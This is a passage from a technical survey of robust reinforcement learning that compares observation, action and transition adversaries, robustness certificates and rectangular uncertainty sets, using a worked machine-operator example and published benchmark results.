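Many policies for discrete actions meet the condition automatically because they use a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If a false reading changes each score by at most δ, each probability stays at least e^(−2δ) times its original value, so α = 1 − e^(−2δ) is enough. For δ = 0.05, α is about 0.095.

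Policies for robots usually draw the action from a normal distribution around the network's output, and for these the condition always fails. If a false reading shifts the mean but not the variance, the ratio of the two densities approaches zero in one tail, so α must be 1 however small the shift. The additive action adversary can still reproduce the effect of the false reading exactly, by adding the difference between the two means to the drawn action.

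### Theorem 5 of the SA-MDP

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that leaves out the dynamics altogether (their Theorem 5). A policy's loss from the worst false readings, from any starting state, is at most

C × the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), with C = 2 [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] R_max,

where ŝ ranges over B(s) and R_max is the largest absolute reward. The proof applies a general bound on how far the values of two policies can differ to the policy and its attacked version. The 1 in the brackets accounts for the different actions in the states visited, and the fraction accounts for the different states that those actions lead to.

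For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C = 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. No policy can have a value above 100, so the bound is uninformative once the distance exceeds 100/19,802, or about 0.005. With γ = 0.9, C is 182 and the bound is uninformative beyond a distance of 0.055. The operator in the table has a distance of 0.1, so its loss is bounded by 18.2, while its actual loss is 0.394.

Part of this weakness comes from the problem itself. Suppose a machine stays in mode x as long as the operator presses a, and breaks otherwise. The operator always presses a when the reading is correct, but fails to with probability d when it is false. Under constant false readings and γ = 0.99, the value is 1/(0.01 + 0.99d). Even a small distance of d = 0.005 lowers it from 100 to 67, because a single mistake is fatal and the chance of making one adds up over a hundred steps.

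The constant C in Theorem 5 is about twice as large as it needs to be when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The advantage formula for comparing two policies gives 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. When rewards can be negative, C is slightly too small, because the proof drops a factor of 1/(1−γ) from the term for immediate rewards. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the reward is 1 per step until the agent takes a fatal action, and −1 on that step and every later one. If false readings cause the fatal action with probability 0.01 per step, the value falls from 2 to 1.921. The loss is 0.079, but the bound in Theorem 5 is 0.06. Restoring the factor gives C = 2R_max/(1−γ)², which raises the bound to 0.08.

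Zhang and colleagues use the theorem mainly to justify a training method that penalizes differences between the policy's responses to neighbouring states. The size of the constant does not matter much for this purpose.

### Whether the ordinary optimal policy is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that penalising sharp responses need not, in principle, reduce reward. They define the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state s as the states in B(s) that have the same optimal actions as s in the ordinary MDP. In their intrinsic state-adversarial MDP, the adversary may show only these states. The ordinary optimal policy acts the same on them as on the true state, so it loses no reward. An earlier version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024),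 assumed that the intrinsic neighbourhood of every state s is the whole of B(s).

The 2025 version replaces the assumption with an estimate of the volume of states that violate it. A state can violate it only if it lies within ε of a tie, where two actions are equally good, or within ε of a point where the optimal value of an action jumps and the best action changes. In a d-dimensional state space, Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate this volume at about O(ε^d), which is tiny when d is large. They prove this for the case where optimal action values vary continuously with the state and only finitely many states have ties.

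That last condition is very restrictive. Ties between two actions usually form a surface that separates the regions where each is better. In any dimension, the states within ε of a surface fill a volume proportional to ε. In a unit square with ties along the middle line and ε = 0.01, they fill 2% of the area, while the states within ε of a single point fill 0.03%. If the state space is a box with two or more dimensions, finitely many points can't separate it into regions. One action must then be optimal everywhere, so the proof covers only problems in which the agent doesn't need to observe the state.

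The exceptional states can also be important even if they take up little volume. For example, when a controller keeps a pole upright by pushing left or right, the best action switches when the pole is vertical. A good controller keeps the pole nearly vertical, so the process spends most of its time among the exceptional states.

This objection has a good reply when optimal values are smooth. Let Q* be the value of taking an action and then acting optimally, and suppose it changes by at most K per unit of state. If the adversary shows ŝ within ε of s, the best action in ŝ is at most 2Kε worse in s than the best action there. The total loss of the ordinary optimal policy is therefore at most 2Kε/(1−γ), even though the policy switches abruptly. Near the vertical, for example, one push the wrong way loses little. The reply fails where the values jump, as in the machine, where a single wrong press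 loses 9 at once.

Even when the ordinary optimal policy is robust, a trained network only approximates it. Li, Zhang and colleagues construct an MDP in which an estimate of Q* can have an arbitrarily small average error even though almost every state has a nearby observation that leads to a wrong action. Keeping the largest error small prevents this, so they train against an approximation of the largest error instead of the average. In tests on simulated robots, their best setting for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, earned a reward of 5,053 without an attack and 4,860 under the worst of six attacks. On Hopper, the reward for the best setting fell from 3,566 to 1,990. In a follow-up, Li, Lv and colleagues vary the adversary's strength during training, which keeps the same optimum but makes it easier for gradient methods to reach.

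### Policies that observation noise cannot change

Random sensor noise is weaker than an adversary, and some policies are immune to it. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, describe noise by a fixed probability T(y|x) of reading y in state x. The noise turns a policy π into the average of π(·|y), weighted by T(y|x). They call a policy maximally robust if the noise does not lower its expected value, and prove that four sets of policies lie one inside the next:

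1. Constant policies, which act the same way in every state.
2. Fixed points, which the averaging leaves unchanged.
3. Policies with zero disadvantage, for which acting once on a noisy reading costs nothing in any state.
4. Maximally robust policies.

Suppose the machine's indicator is wrong 20% of the time. A fixed point must then satisfy π(a|x) = 0.8π(a|x) + 0.2π(a|y), so π(a|x) = π(a|y), and the only fixed points are constant policies. From a uniform start, each has value 1.818, compared with 3.571 for following the noisy indicator. If an interlock made both buttons safe, every policy would have zero disadvantage, constant or not. The largest set also contains policies that noise improves, such as the mismatching operator's, whose value rises from 1 with a correct indicator to 1.220 with this one.

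A policy can be a fixed point of sensor noise and still be vulnerable to an adversary. Suppose a policy presses button a in the left state, presses button b in the right state, and tosses a coin between them in the middle state. If the sensor reads the middle state as left or right equally often and reads the other two correctly, the noise leaves the policy unchanged. But an adversary who chooses the reading in the middle state can choose which button the policy presses there.

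The lexicographic objectives in the title refer to the training method. The designer sets a limit on how much reward the policy may give up, and training makes the policy as robust as possible within that limit.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered it impossible to certify a minimum reward for most tasks. For the Atari game Pong, they could guarantee that no permitted change to the image would alter any action in their test games, so the score would stay the same. Several later certificates do guarantee a minimum reward, but most cover only observation adversaries.

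Pedley and colleagues calculate their certified loss by multiplying the constant from Theorem 5 by their bound on the network's sensitivity and the range ε of the false readings. For a policy with normally distributed actions, a standard deviation of 1, a network bound of 1 and γ = 0.99, the certified loss exceeds the largest possible value once ε passes 0.013. Li, Zhang and colleagues attack Hopper with a larger ε, 0.075. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose. They also give a sharper one that depends on which states the policy visits, but pruning the network is no longer guaranteed to improve it.

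*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes a policy with finite memory and a minimum acceptable value, and computes how far the probabilities of the readings may deviate from the assumed ones before the value drops below that minimum. More deviation can only lower the worst-case value, so the algorithm can approximate the limit by bisection. For example, if the machine's indicator is wrong with probability δ, the matching operator has value 1/(0.1 + 0.9δ), so a minimum of 5 allows δ up to 0.111. The method handles problems with tens of thousands of states and assumes that actions and dynamics stay as modelled.

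Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a policy that adds random noise to each observation before acting on it, which smooths its response. The certificate applies only to this smoothed policy, not to the original. It assumes a limit on the adversary's total perturbation over an episode, whereas Pedley and colleagues limit each step. If the total is measured as the square root of the sum of squares, a budget of 1 spread evenly over 100 steps allows a perturbation of 0.1 per step. The certified quantity also penalises variable returns. Training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified lower bound, but too much aversion lowered it again.

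*Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, by Chen and colleagues, pursues a related goal but gives no usable certificate. Given a tolerated loss, its method looks for the largest set of false readings that keeps the loss within that tolerance, with a separate range for each measurement. The loss can exceed the tolerance by at most γ² A²/(2α(1−γ)³), where A is the largest absolute advantage and α is a penalty weight unrelated to the α of a PR-MDP. For the matching policy in the machine, A = 9 and the bound is 32,805/α. The paper's experiments use α between 0.0075 and 0.25, which would make this bound at least 131,220.

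Certificates that include action errors are rarer. *CORE-RL* (2026) perturbs observations and actions and, treating the policy as a black box, estimates the probability of failure from 10,000 trial episodes per setting. One policy failed in 2.7% to 3.1% of episodes across eight combinations of the two perturbations, with upper confidence limits below 3.6%, under the permitted 5%. These limits hold for the perturbations used in the trials, and an attacker could exceed them by finding worse perturbations within the same range.

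## Must the adversary choose independently at every state and step?

In a rectangular robust MDP, the adversary chooses separately for every state, but few physical faults work that way. A sensor usually has the same offset wherever the robot goes, and a robot that is heavier than expected is heavier in every position. Modeling such a fault as independent choices is safe because the resulting set of kernels includes every kernel the fault can produce. A policy's worst-case value over that set is therefore a lower bound on its worst-case value under the fault. But the bound can be very loose, and it can hide how much a policy gains from memory.

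### Why independent choices make the problem easy

The robust Bellman equation takes the worst transition rows for each state separately. Its value is correct only if a single kernel in the uncertainty set contains the worst rows for every state. A rectangular set always contains such a kernel, since it allows any permitted rows for one state to be combined with any permitted rows for another.

A fault that ties the states together may have no such kernel. Suppose a guard inside the machine can sit off-centre, so that safe presses fail with probability θ in mode x and 0.1 − θ in mode y, for some fixed θ between 0 and 0.1. The worst θ is 0.1 for x and 0 for y, so the robust Bellman equation uses a failure probability of 0.1 in both modes and values the matching policy at 5.263. But if the machine starts in x or y with equal probability, a press fails with probability 0.05 on average for any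 θ, and the value is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.897.

Grand-Clément proves that the requirement cannot be weakened in general. For any closed and bounded uncertainty set, three statements are equivalent:

- The robust Bellman equation gives the best worst-case value over the set's convex hull, for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors.
- For any table of values, some kernel in the set is worst in every state at once.
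- The set's convex hull is s-rectangular.

A companion theorem shows that, if the set is convex and there are at least two states and two actions, a policy that is best from every starting state exists for every choice of rewards and discount factor only when the set is s-rectangular. A deterministic policy of this kind always exists only when the set's convex hull is (s,a)-rectangular.

The condition "for all rewards" matters because the proofs use one-step problems with γ = 0 and rewards that may depend on the next state. A particular problem can therefore be easy even though its set is not rectangular. For example, suppose a worn bearing makes safe presses fail with the same unknown probability, up to 0.1, in both modes. This ties the two modes together, but 0.1 is the worst value in both, so the Bellman equation still gives the right answer, 5.263.

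Speed is a practical reason to accept a loose bound. The algorithms in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) solve several common kinds of s-rectangular problem orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers. Solving these problems often takes only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary MDP.

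### Faults that stay the same everywhere

Suppose the mass of a cart on a rail lies between 0.8 and 1.25 times its expected value. The controller pushes forwards at full force for ten steps, then backwards for ten. With the expected mass, the cart reaches 1 metre per second and then stops. Any other fixed mass changes the top speed, but the cart still stops. Under the s-rectangular relaxation, the cart can be light on the first stretch of rail and heavy on the second. It then reaches 1.25 metres per second, loses only 0.8, and ends up moving at 0.45 metres per second.

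A position sensor that always reads 0.05 metres too high makes the controller swing the cart around a point 0.05 metres from the centre, which does little harm. An SA-MDP also allows the error to depend on the cart's velocity. The error can then always add force in the direction the cart is moving, and on a frictionless rail each swing is wider than the last.

### An adversary that commits to one swap

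Suppose the machine's indicator shows either the correct mode throughout the run or the wrong mode throughout, and always reports a failure correctly. The machine starts in x or y with equal probability. An operator can choose the first button by tossing a coin and remember the result. If the press fails, the run is worth 1. If the machine survives, the operator knows whether the indicator is swapped and can press the right button forever, so the run is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the average over the two outcomes is 5.5.

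No policy can guarantee more. If the adversary tosses a fair coin to decide whether to swap, the first reading carries no information, and the first press fails half the time whatever the operator does.

Without memory, the operator can only follow the reading with some average probability p. The chance of pressing the right button is then p if the indicator is correct and 1 − p if it is swapped. The smaller of the two is at most 1/2, so the guaranteed value is at most 1/(1 − 0.9 × ½) = 1.818. No policy can guarantee more than this when the adversary chooses afresh at each step. The gain from 1.818 to 5.5 therefore comes entirely from memory, and it grows with the horizon. At γ = 0.99, the two values are 1.980 and 50.5.

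A committed swap also escapes the argument that an observation adversary needs a policy-dependent set. If each state always produces its own distinct reading, we can describe the process by its readings r instead of its true states. An observation rule ν then gives the kernel

P_ν(r'|r,a) = P(ν⁻¹(r')|ν⁻¹(r),a),

where ν⁻¹(r) is the state that produces reading r. No policy appears in this formula. With the rewards and starting distribution relabelled in the same way, the problem becomes a robust MDP with one kernel per possible fault, and the match is exact for every policy, with or without memory. A constant sensor offset is a fault of this kind, apart from what happens at the ends of the sensor's range. But the set is generally not rectangular, because one choice of ν fixes the rows of all states.

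For the machine, the relabelled kernel is the one with the wires crossed in both modes. The two faults lead to different best guaranteed values from a uniform start once the adversary can choose separately for each mode. In the table, the adversary always chooses before the operator presses.

| What the adversary chooses | Swapped indicator | Crossed wires |
|---|---|---|
| Once, for both modes together | 5.5 | 5.5 |
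| Once, separately for each mode | 1.818 | 3.659 |
| Afresh at every step | 1.818 | 1.818 |

If the adversary chooses the indicator's reading separately in each mode, it can show x in both, and the operator then learns nothing from the indicator. If it instead crosses the wires separately in each mode, the operator still sees the mode and can test each mode once. When one mode's wiring is known, the value is 5.5 in the other mode and K in the known one, where K = 1 + 0.45 (K + 5.5), so K = 6.318. Before any test, the value is 1 + 0.45 × (6.318 + 5.5)/2 = 3.659.

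Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, examine 36 combinations of controller and adversary and trace the failures of dynamic programming to the controller's ability to learn about the adversary. When the controller can randomise and the set is s-rectangular, dynamic programming fails only if the set is not convex, the adversary's choice is fixed, and the policy can change over time. All three conditions hold for the separately crossed wires. If a loose connection could cross any share of the presses at random, from none to all, the set would be convex. The adversary could then cross half of the presses in each mode, so the controller could learn nothing from past presses and the value would fall to 1.818.

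An operator who wrongly assumes that the adversary's choice is fixed can get a lower return. If the adversary can change its choice, an operator who tosses a coin once and then trusts the result gets only 1 + 0.9 × ½ × 1 = 1.45, because the adversary reverses the indicator after the first safe press. An operator who tosses a coin at every step still gets 1.818. Wang and colleagues suggest a history-dependent adversary for environments with hidden variables, since such environments look history-dependent to the controller. A fixed adversary suits an environment that is itself an MDP with unknown probabilities.

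### What a changing adversary sees

A kernel that changes from step to step can respond to what is happening in the process. Grand-Clément distinguishes three adversaries, all of which know the past and pick a new kernel from the same set at each step:

1. The first sees the current state and the agent's action.
2. The second sees the current state but not the action.
3. The third sees neither, and learns the current state only after it has chosen.

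For the first adversary, only the list of permitted rows for each state-action pair matters, so constraints linking different pairs have no effect. The uncertainty set can therefore be replaced by its (s,a)-rectangular extension, the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it, without changing the problem. The same holds for the second adversary with the s-rectangular extension. Rectangularity therefore exactly describes a disturbance that changes at every step and responds to the state, as a deliberate attacker might. In both cases the agent has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, because past steps give it no information that helps later.

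The third adversary is different unless the set is already s-rectangular. Because it must act without knowing the current state, it faces a partially observable MDP even when the agent's policy is fixed. Its belief about the current state is the row it chose for the previous state and action. Grand-Clément proves that its best choice depends only on this belief, and that the worst-case value satisfies a Bellman equation over beliefs.

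Even this blind adversary can do much more damage than a fixed kernel. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a process with two states and one action earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One kernel sends both states to the first state, another sends both to the second, and the adversary may also mix the two. An adversary that alternates between the kernels forces a move at every step, so the reward is always 0. If it must keep one mixture for the whole run, it can lower the value only to 4.986 at γ = 0.9.

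A second example shows what the adversary's blindness is worth to the agent. The process starts in a near state or a far state with equal probability. Reaching the goal from the near state earns 1, the goal and the dead end are final, and γ = 1/2. There are two kernels:

| State and action | Under kernel 1 | Under kernel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Near, first action | Goal | Dead end |
| Near, second action | Dead end | Goal |
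| Far, either action | Dead end | Near |

The adversary wants kernel 1 in the far state and wants to guess the agent's action in the near state. At the first step, it doesn't know which state the process is in. If the process is still running at the second step, it must have gone from far to near under kernel 2, so the adversary knows the state and the agent can do no better than toss a coin.

Let z be the probability that the agent takes the first action if it starts in the near state. If the adversary begins with kernel 1, the agent earns z/2. If the adversary begins with kernel 2, the agent earns (1−z)/2 from a near start plus 1/8 from a far start, which is the product of the starting probability, the discount and the coin probability, each ½. The agent's guaranteed return is highest when the two totals are equal, which gives z = 5/8 and a return of 5/16.

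A stationary policy must use the same z at both steps, so the last term becomes ¼ min(z, 1−z). The best choice is then z = 3/5, and the guarantee falls to 3/10. The agent does better by changing its policy over time because the adversary's knowledge also changes.

We can also solve the example for the other adversaries, with the agent free to use memory.

| Adversary | Best guaranteed value |
|---|---|
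| Chooses at every step, seeing the state and action | 0 |
| Chooses at every step, seeing the state | 1/4 |
| Chooses at every step, seeing neither | 5/16 |
| Chooses one kernel for the whole run | 3/8 |

In the last case, an agent that reaches the near state from the far state knows that kernel 2 applies and always takes the second action.

Under an observation adversary, the agent cannot see the state and has to plan over beliefs, while attacking a fixed policy is still an ordinary MDP. Under the third adversary, the agent sees everything, but finding the worst attack on even a fixed policy requires planning over beliefs. Hiding information from the operator lowers the machine's value from 10 to 1.818, whereas hiding it from the adversary raises the agent's guarantee here from 1/4 to 5/16.

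### Weaker conditions and the faults they fit

Some sets tie the states together in a way that still allows efficient methods. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write every row as a mixture of r shared distributions, called factors:

P(s'|s,a) = Σ_i u_i(s,a) w_i(s').

In the factor model, each transition distribution is a weighted sum of factors w_i. The weights u_i are known, and the adversary chooses the factors. If it chooses each factor independently of the others, the uncertainty set is r-rectangular. Without this independence, the model can represent any uncertainty set, so solving it is as hard as solving the general problem.

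The worn bearing fits this model with two factors. All safe presses use the first, which leads to x, y or F with uncertain probabilities, and all wrong presses use the second, which always leads to F. A shared motor or power supply could be modelled similarly. A sensor offset does not fit in general, because it changes which row belongs to which reading, while the model keeps the weights u_i fixed.

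Tying the adversary's choices across states does not always change the worst-case value. Grand-Clément shows that if the reward does not depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst-case value under an r-rectangular set as under its (s,a)-rectangular extension, because each factor has a choice that is worst for all the states that use it. The off-centre guard is therefore not r-rectangular, since its value is 6.897 with tied choices and 5.263 with independent ones.

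When rewards depend on the next state, the same shift in a factor can hurt in one state and help in another, and the equivalence no longer holds. Grand-Clément gives an example with one factor, two states and two actions. At γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.333, while a policy that observes a single transition and then adapts guarantees −2.658. Even with only one factor, evaluating a fixed policy becomes NP-hard in general. The efficient algorithm of Goyal and Grand-Clement assumes rewards that depend only on the state and action.

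Another model, known as "lightning does not strike twice", lets the adversary depart from the expected kernel at most K times in a run. Suppose that each departure makes a safe press fail with probability 0.1. With one departure left, the matching policy is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.1, and with two left it is worth 1 + 0.81 × 9.1 = 8.371. With ten left, it is worth 5.839, close to its value of 5.263 when departures are unlimited. The model suits an actuator that jams occasionally but not one that is permanently worn.

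The best policy can depend on how many slips remain. In the version of the machine with a third button, c, pressing c leads to the slow mode and is worth 8.2. If the adversary cannot interfere with c, then with two slips left the operator should keep matching. With three left, matching is worth 1 + 0.81 × 8.371 = 7.781, so the operator should press c. Following this policy requires knowing the count, but a slip that the machine survives looks like any other step. Grand-Clément raises the same objection to the model, which assumes that the agent sees which kernel the adversary used.

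The k-rectangular model generalises this idea to processes with a fixed number of steps in which no state occurs twice. The rows the agent has seen in some states limit the choices that remain possible in the others. The uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for any group of unseen states, at most k different sets of choices can remain. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, and a limit of K slips gives k = K + 1. Labelling each state with the remaining choices turns the problem into an (s,a)-rectangular one with at most k times as many states.

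In a version of the machine with a fixed number of steps, the committed crossing of the wires has k = 3, since the operator may know that the wires are straight, know that they are crossed, or not know which. But the k-rectangular model lets the adversary see each action before it chooses. It can wait for the first press and then commit to the wiring that makes that press fail, so every policy has value 1. The model captures the link between the modes, but tossing a coin to choose the first press no longer helps the operator.

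### Sets without such structure

Limiting the total error in the kernel is another natural way to tie states together. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study balls that bound the distance between the whole kernel and its estimate. They point out that the share of the smallest surrounding rectangular set that such a ball fills shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. In ten dimensions, for example, a ball fills about 0.25% of the cube around it.

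Volume does not reliably predict the loss in value, though. Suppose the machine had n modes, each with its own safe button, and a safe press led to a random mode. If each mode's failure probability could independently be as high as 0.1, the matching policy's worst-case value would be 5.263 for any n. If instead the squares of the failure probabilities could add up to at most 0.01, the average failure probability would be at most 0.1/√n, and the worst-case value would be 6.111 for two modes and 9.174 for a hundred. The rectangular bound of 5.263 is then too low, but by less than a factor of two.

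Kumar and colleagues evaluate a policy by writing the ball as a union of (s,a)-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the error budget among the state-action pairs. For each division, the worst kernel shifts probability in the same direction in every row, by an amount that depends on the row's share of the budget, so the search is over one direction and one division. They show that the standard NP-hardness proof does not cover these sets, but not that evaluation is easy. They also assume that every kernel in the ball is valid. No ball of positive radius satisfies this if the estimated kernel contains a zero, as the machine's kernel does.

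Other faults have only a few possible forms, such as three payloads or a few sensor offsets. Evaluating a policy is then simple, since the designer can compute its value under each kernel and take the lowest. But Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy can be NP-hard when the set of kernels is finite. Grand-Clément notes that the problem is also NP-hard for history-dependent policies with only two kernels.

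The hardness result contradicts several earlier papers, which claimed that projected subgradient descent comes close to the best policy for any closed and bounded set of kernels. Kumar and colleagues cite a guarantee of this kind. The method finds the worst kernel for the current policy, changes the policy slightly in the direction that helps most under that kernel, and repeats.

Kitamura and colleagues refute the claim with an example that has three states, two actions and two deterministic kernels. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Every small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, so the method stays close to that policy if it starts there. The guarantee holds when each policy has a unique worst kernel, and it also holds for (s,a)-rectangular sets. Whether it holds for s-rectangular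 sets is still an open question.

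## Does robustness to one adversary carry over to another?

Designers rarely know which adversary a policy will meet, so they train against one and hope that the policy also withstands the others. We can check each combination on the machine. In the table below, rows give the adversary that the operator prepared for, and columns give the adversary that then acts. The action adversary replaces a press with probability α = 0.1, and all values are from mode x.

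| Robust against | Tested against false readings | Tested against replaced actions | Tested against changed transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False readings | "Always a" keeps 2.636 | Counterexample: 2.636 falls to 2.361 | Counterexample: 2.636 falls to 1 |
| Replaced actions | Counterexample: 5.263 falls to 1 | Matching is best, at 5.263 | Counterexample, with an interlock: 10 falls to 5.263 |
| Changed transitions | Counterexample: 5.263 falls to 1 | Proof for contamination sets; counterexample for divergence sets: 10 falls to 5.263 | Matching is best, at 5.263 |

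The policy "always a" ignores the indicator but depends on the button working. Its value of 1 in the first row comes from a kernel under which a always fails in x.

An indicator that always shows the wrong mode reduces the matching policy's value from 5.263 to 1. The other counterexample in the second row is the interlock, which makes both buttons safe but does not stop a bearing from failing.

In the last row, the operator prepared for 10% contamination. When rewards depend only on the state, that guarantee also covers replaced presses, because the contamination set contains the set for replaced presses. Guarantees for other uncertainty sets may not cover them. Many papers limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is infinite if the first allows an outcome that the second rules out. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve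 Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) proves that the worst kernel in such a set multiplies each ordinary transition probability by a positive factor, so an impossible next state stays impossible. Since a safe press never leads to F, the policy chosen for such a set is worth 10 however large the set is, but replaced presses lower its value to 5.263.

### When a guarantee does carry over

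The comparison between replaced presses and false readings is not quite even, because the indicator may be wrong at every step while the action adversary acts on only one press in ten. Suppose instead that the indicator glitches with probability α at each step, and that the adversary chooses the reading only during a glitch. An operator in state s then takes action a with probability

(1−α) π(a|s) + α π(a|ŝ),

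where ŝ is the false reading. A PR-MDP adversary can produce the same probabilities by drawing its own action from π(·|ŝ). Every policy that acts on the current reading is therefore worth at least as much against glitches as it is in the PR-MDP with the same α. The policy does not have to be smooth for this to hold, unlike in the bounds for sensors that are always slightly wrong.

Write W for a policy's worst-case value against each adversary. If rewards depend only on the state, then

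W_glitch(π) ≥ W_PR(π) ≥ W_contamination(π).

Neither inequality holds in reverse, as "always a" shows for the first and the interlock for the second.

Training against the broadest adversary in this order gives a valid guarantee, but it can select the wrong policy. This can happen in the version of the machine with a third button, c, which leads to the slow mode that no button can break. In the next table, each adversary acts with probability 0.1.

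| Policy | No adversary | Indicator glitches | Replaced presses | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 10 | 5.263 | 5.263 | 5.263 |
| Press c at once | 8.2 | 8.2 | 7.48 | 4.411 |

Contamination can break the machine in the slow mode too, so an operator who prepares for contamination keeps matching. This operator earns less than one who presses c, by 2.937 against glitches and by 2.217 against replaced presses.

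### Training against an action adversary, testing on a different robot

Tessler and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots against PR-MDP and NR-MDP adversaries, then tested the policies without an adversary on robots with altered mass. They began with Hopper, a one-legged robot, and tried five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, four ratios of agent updates to adversary updates, and three ways of exploring. They trained every configuration with five random seeds and evaluated the final policy over 100 episodes. The baseline was DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions, trained without an adversary.

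The PR-MDP version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The NR-MDP version often did well, but its results followed no clear pattern as the settings changed. Tessler and colleagues then fixed one configuration of each version and applied it to other robots. In most cases, both versions beat the baseline, even when the mass had not changed.

InvertedPendulum, in which a cart balances a pole, was an exception, with the PR-MDP version doing worse than the baseline. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings chosen for Hopper may not suit this task, or that an adversary with α = 0.1 is strong enough to stop the agent from learning to balance at all.

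The settings for Hopper were chosen using the altered masses, so the Hopper result shows only that some value of α helps there. The results on the other robots are better evidence because the settings were already fixed.

Viano and colleagues tested their imitation learner in a similar way. They trained an expert in the default simulator, which stood in for the real world, and changed the friction or the mass in the learner's simulator. They then trained the learner against an opponent in the altered simulator and tested it in the default one. With a suitable α, it did better than the same imitation method without an opponent, but choosing α required limited access to the deployment environment.

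The three-button machine shows why this access matters. Against a PR-MDP adversary, matching is the better policy if α is below 1/36 (about 0.028), and pressing c is better above that. After deployment, matching earns more if nothing goes wrong, but pressing c earns more if a and b fail in 10% of safe presses. A designer who can try several values of α on the real machine will find the better policy in both cases, but that is little evidence of how well a designer without such access would do.

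### Training against false states, testing in a changed environment

Ding and colleagues come closer to testing whether robustness carries over. They built eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks whose training environments contain misleading correlations. In one task, traffic in training is heavy by day and light at night, and the test environment breaks this link. They compared soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method without robust training, with two methods that disturb the states during training. One adds Gaussian noise, and the other, ATLA, alternates between training the agent and training an observation adversary.

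The table gives average rewards in the changed environments, as a fraction of what SAC earns when the environment does not change.

| Task | SAC | Observation adversary (ATLA) | Gaussian noise on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
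| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Training against the observation adversary helped on four tasks and hurt on four, and on average it made almost no difference. Many of the differences were smaller than the spread between runs, which was often 0.1 or more. The tasks were not too hard, since Ding and colleagues' own method, which trains on data where they have deliberately broken the correlations, averaged 0.91.

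They also tested in the opposite direction whether their own method, trained on broken correlations, could handle Gaussian noise on the Lift task. With a noise scale of 0.01, SAC earned 0.77, a policy trained on that noise earned 0.96, and their method earned 0.94. With a noise scale of 0.1, the same three policies earned 0.46, 0.51 and 0.44, so their method protected only against small noise. A policy trained at the larger scale earned 0.39 there, but the spreads of 0.15 to 0.23 are too wide to rank these four results.

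### One policy under several attacks

McMahan and colleagues' grid experiment compares attackers rather than defences, since the policy was not trained against any of them. Each step into lava reduces the total reward by 20, so the totals of −100 under observation attacks and −160 under action attacks correspond to five and eight such steps. The attackers could act without limit in the regions open to them, so these totals are not a comparison of equally strong attacks.

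Their defence is more relevant to transfer. It keeps the agent out of the regions where the attacker can act, so it works whether the attacker would use false observations, replaced actions or forced moves there. This kind of transfer needs neither a smooth policy nor a kernel set that contains the attack. Pressing c in the machine has a similar effect, but it stops working when nature can also break the slow mode.

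### Two explanations for the gains

Training against an action adversary could help on a heavier robot for two reasons. Any disturbance during training may act as a regulariser, discouraging the policy from relying on exact details of the simulator, much as a penalty on large weights discourages a network from fitting noise. Alternatively, the heavier robot's transition kernel may lie in the set that the adversary could produce, in which case the training guarantee applies.

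Membership of the heavier robot's kernel in the set cannot explain the gains of the PR-MDP version. Tessler and colleagues used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the state and the action fully determine the next state. Every kernel in a PR-MDP set leads to the unmodified robot's next state with a probability of at least 1−α. A heavier robot never reaches that state, except where the extra mass makes no difference, so its kernel lies outside the set for every α below 1. Viano and colleagues also tested in MuJoCo, and their condition that the set contain the real kernel fails for the same reason when friction or mass changes the next state.

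Membership in the uncertainty set is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary. The policy's worst-case value in the PR-MDP may still be a lower bound on its value on the heavier robot, but the reduction does not prove this. The NR-MDP can reproduce a heavier cart exactly, as the example with a frictionless rail showed, but not a lighter one. Testing both heavier and lighter robots can therefore separate membership from regularisation as explanations for the NR-MDP's gains. If the gains came only from membership, they should appear for heavier robots and not for lighter ones, whereas there is no reason to expect a regularising effect to favour either.

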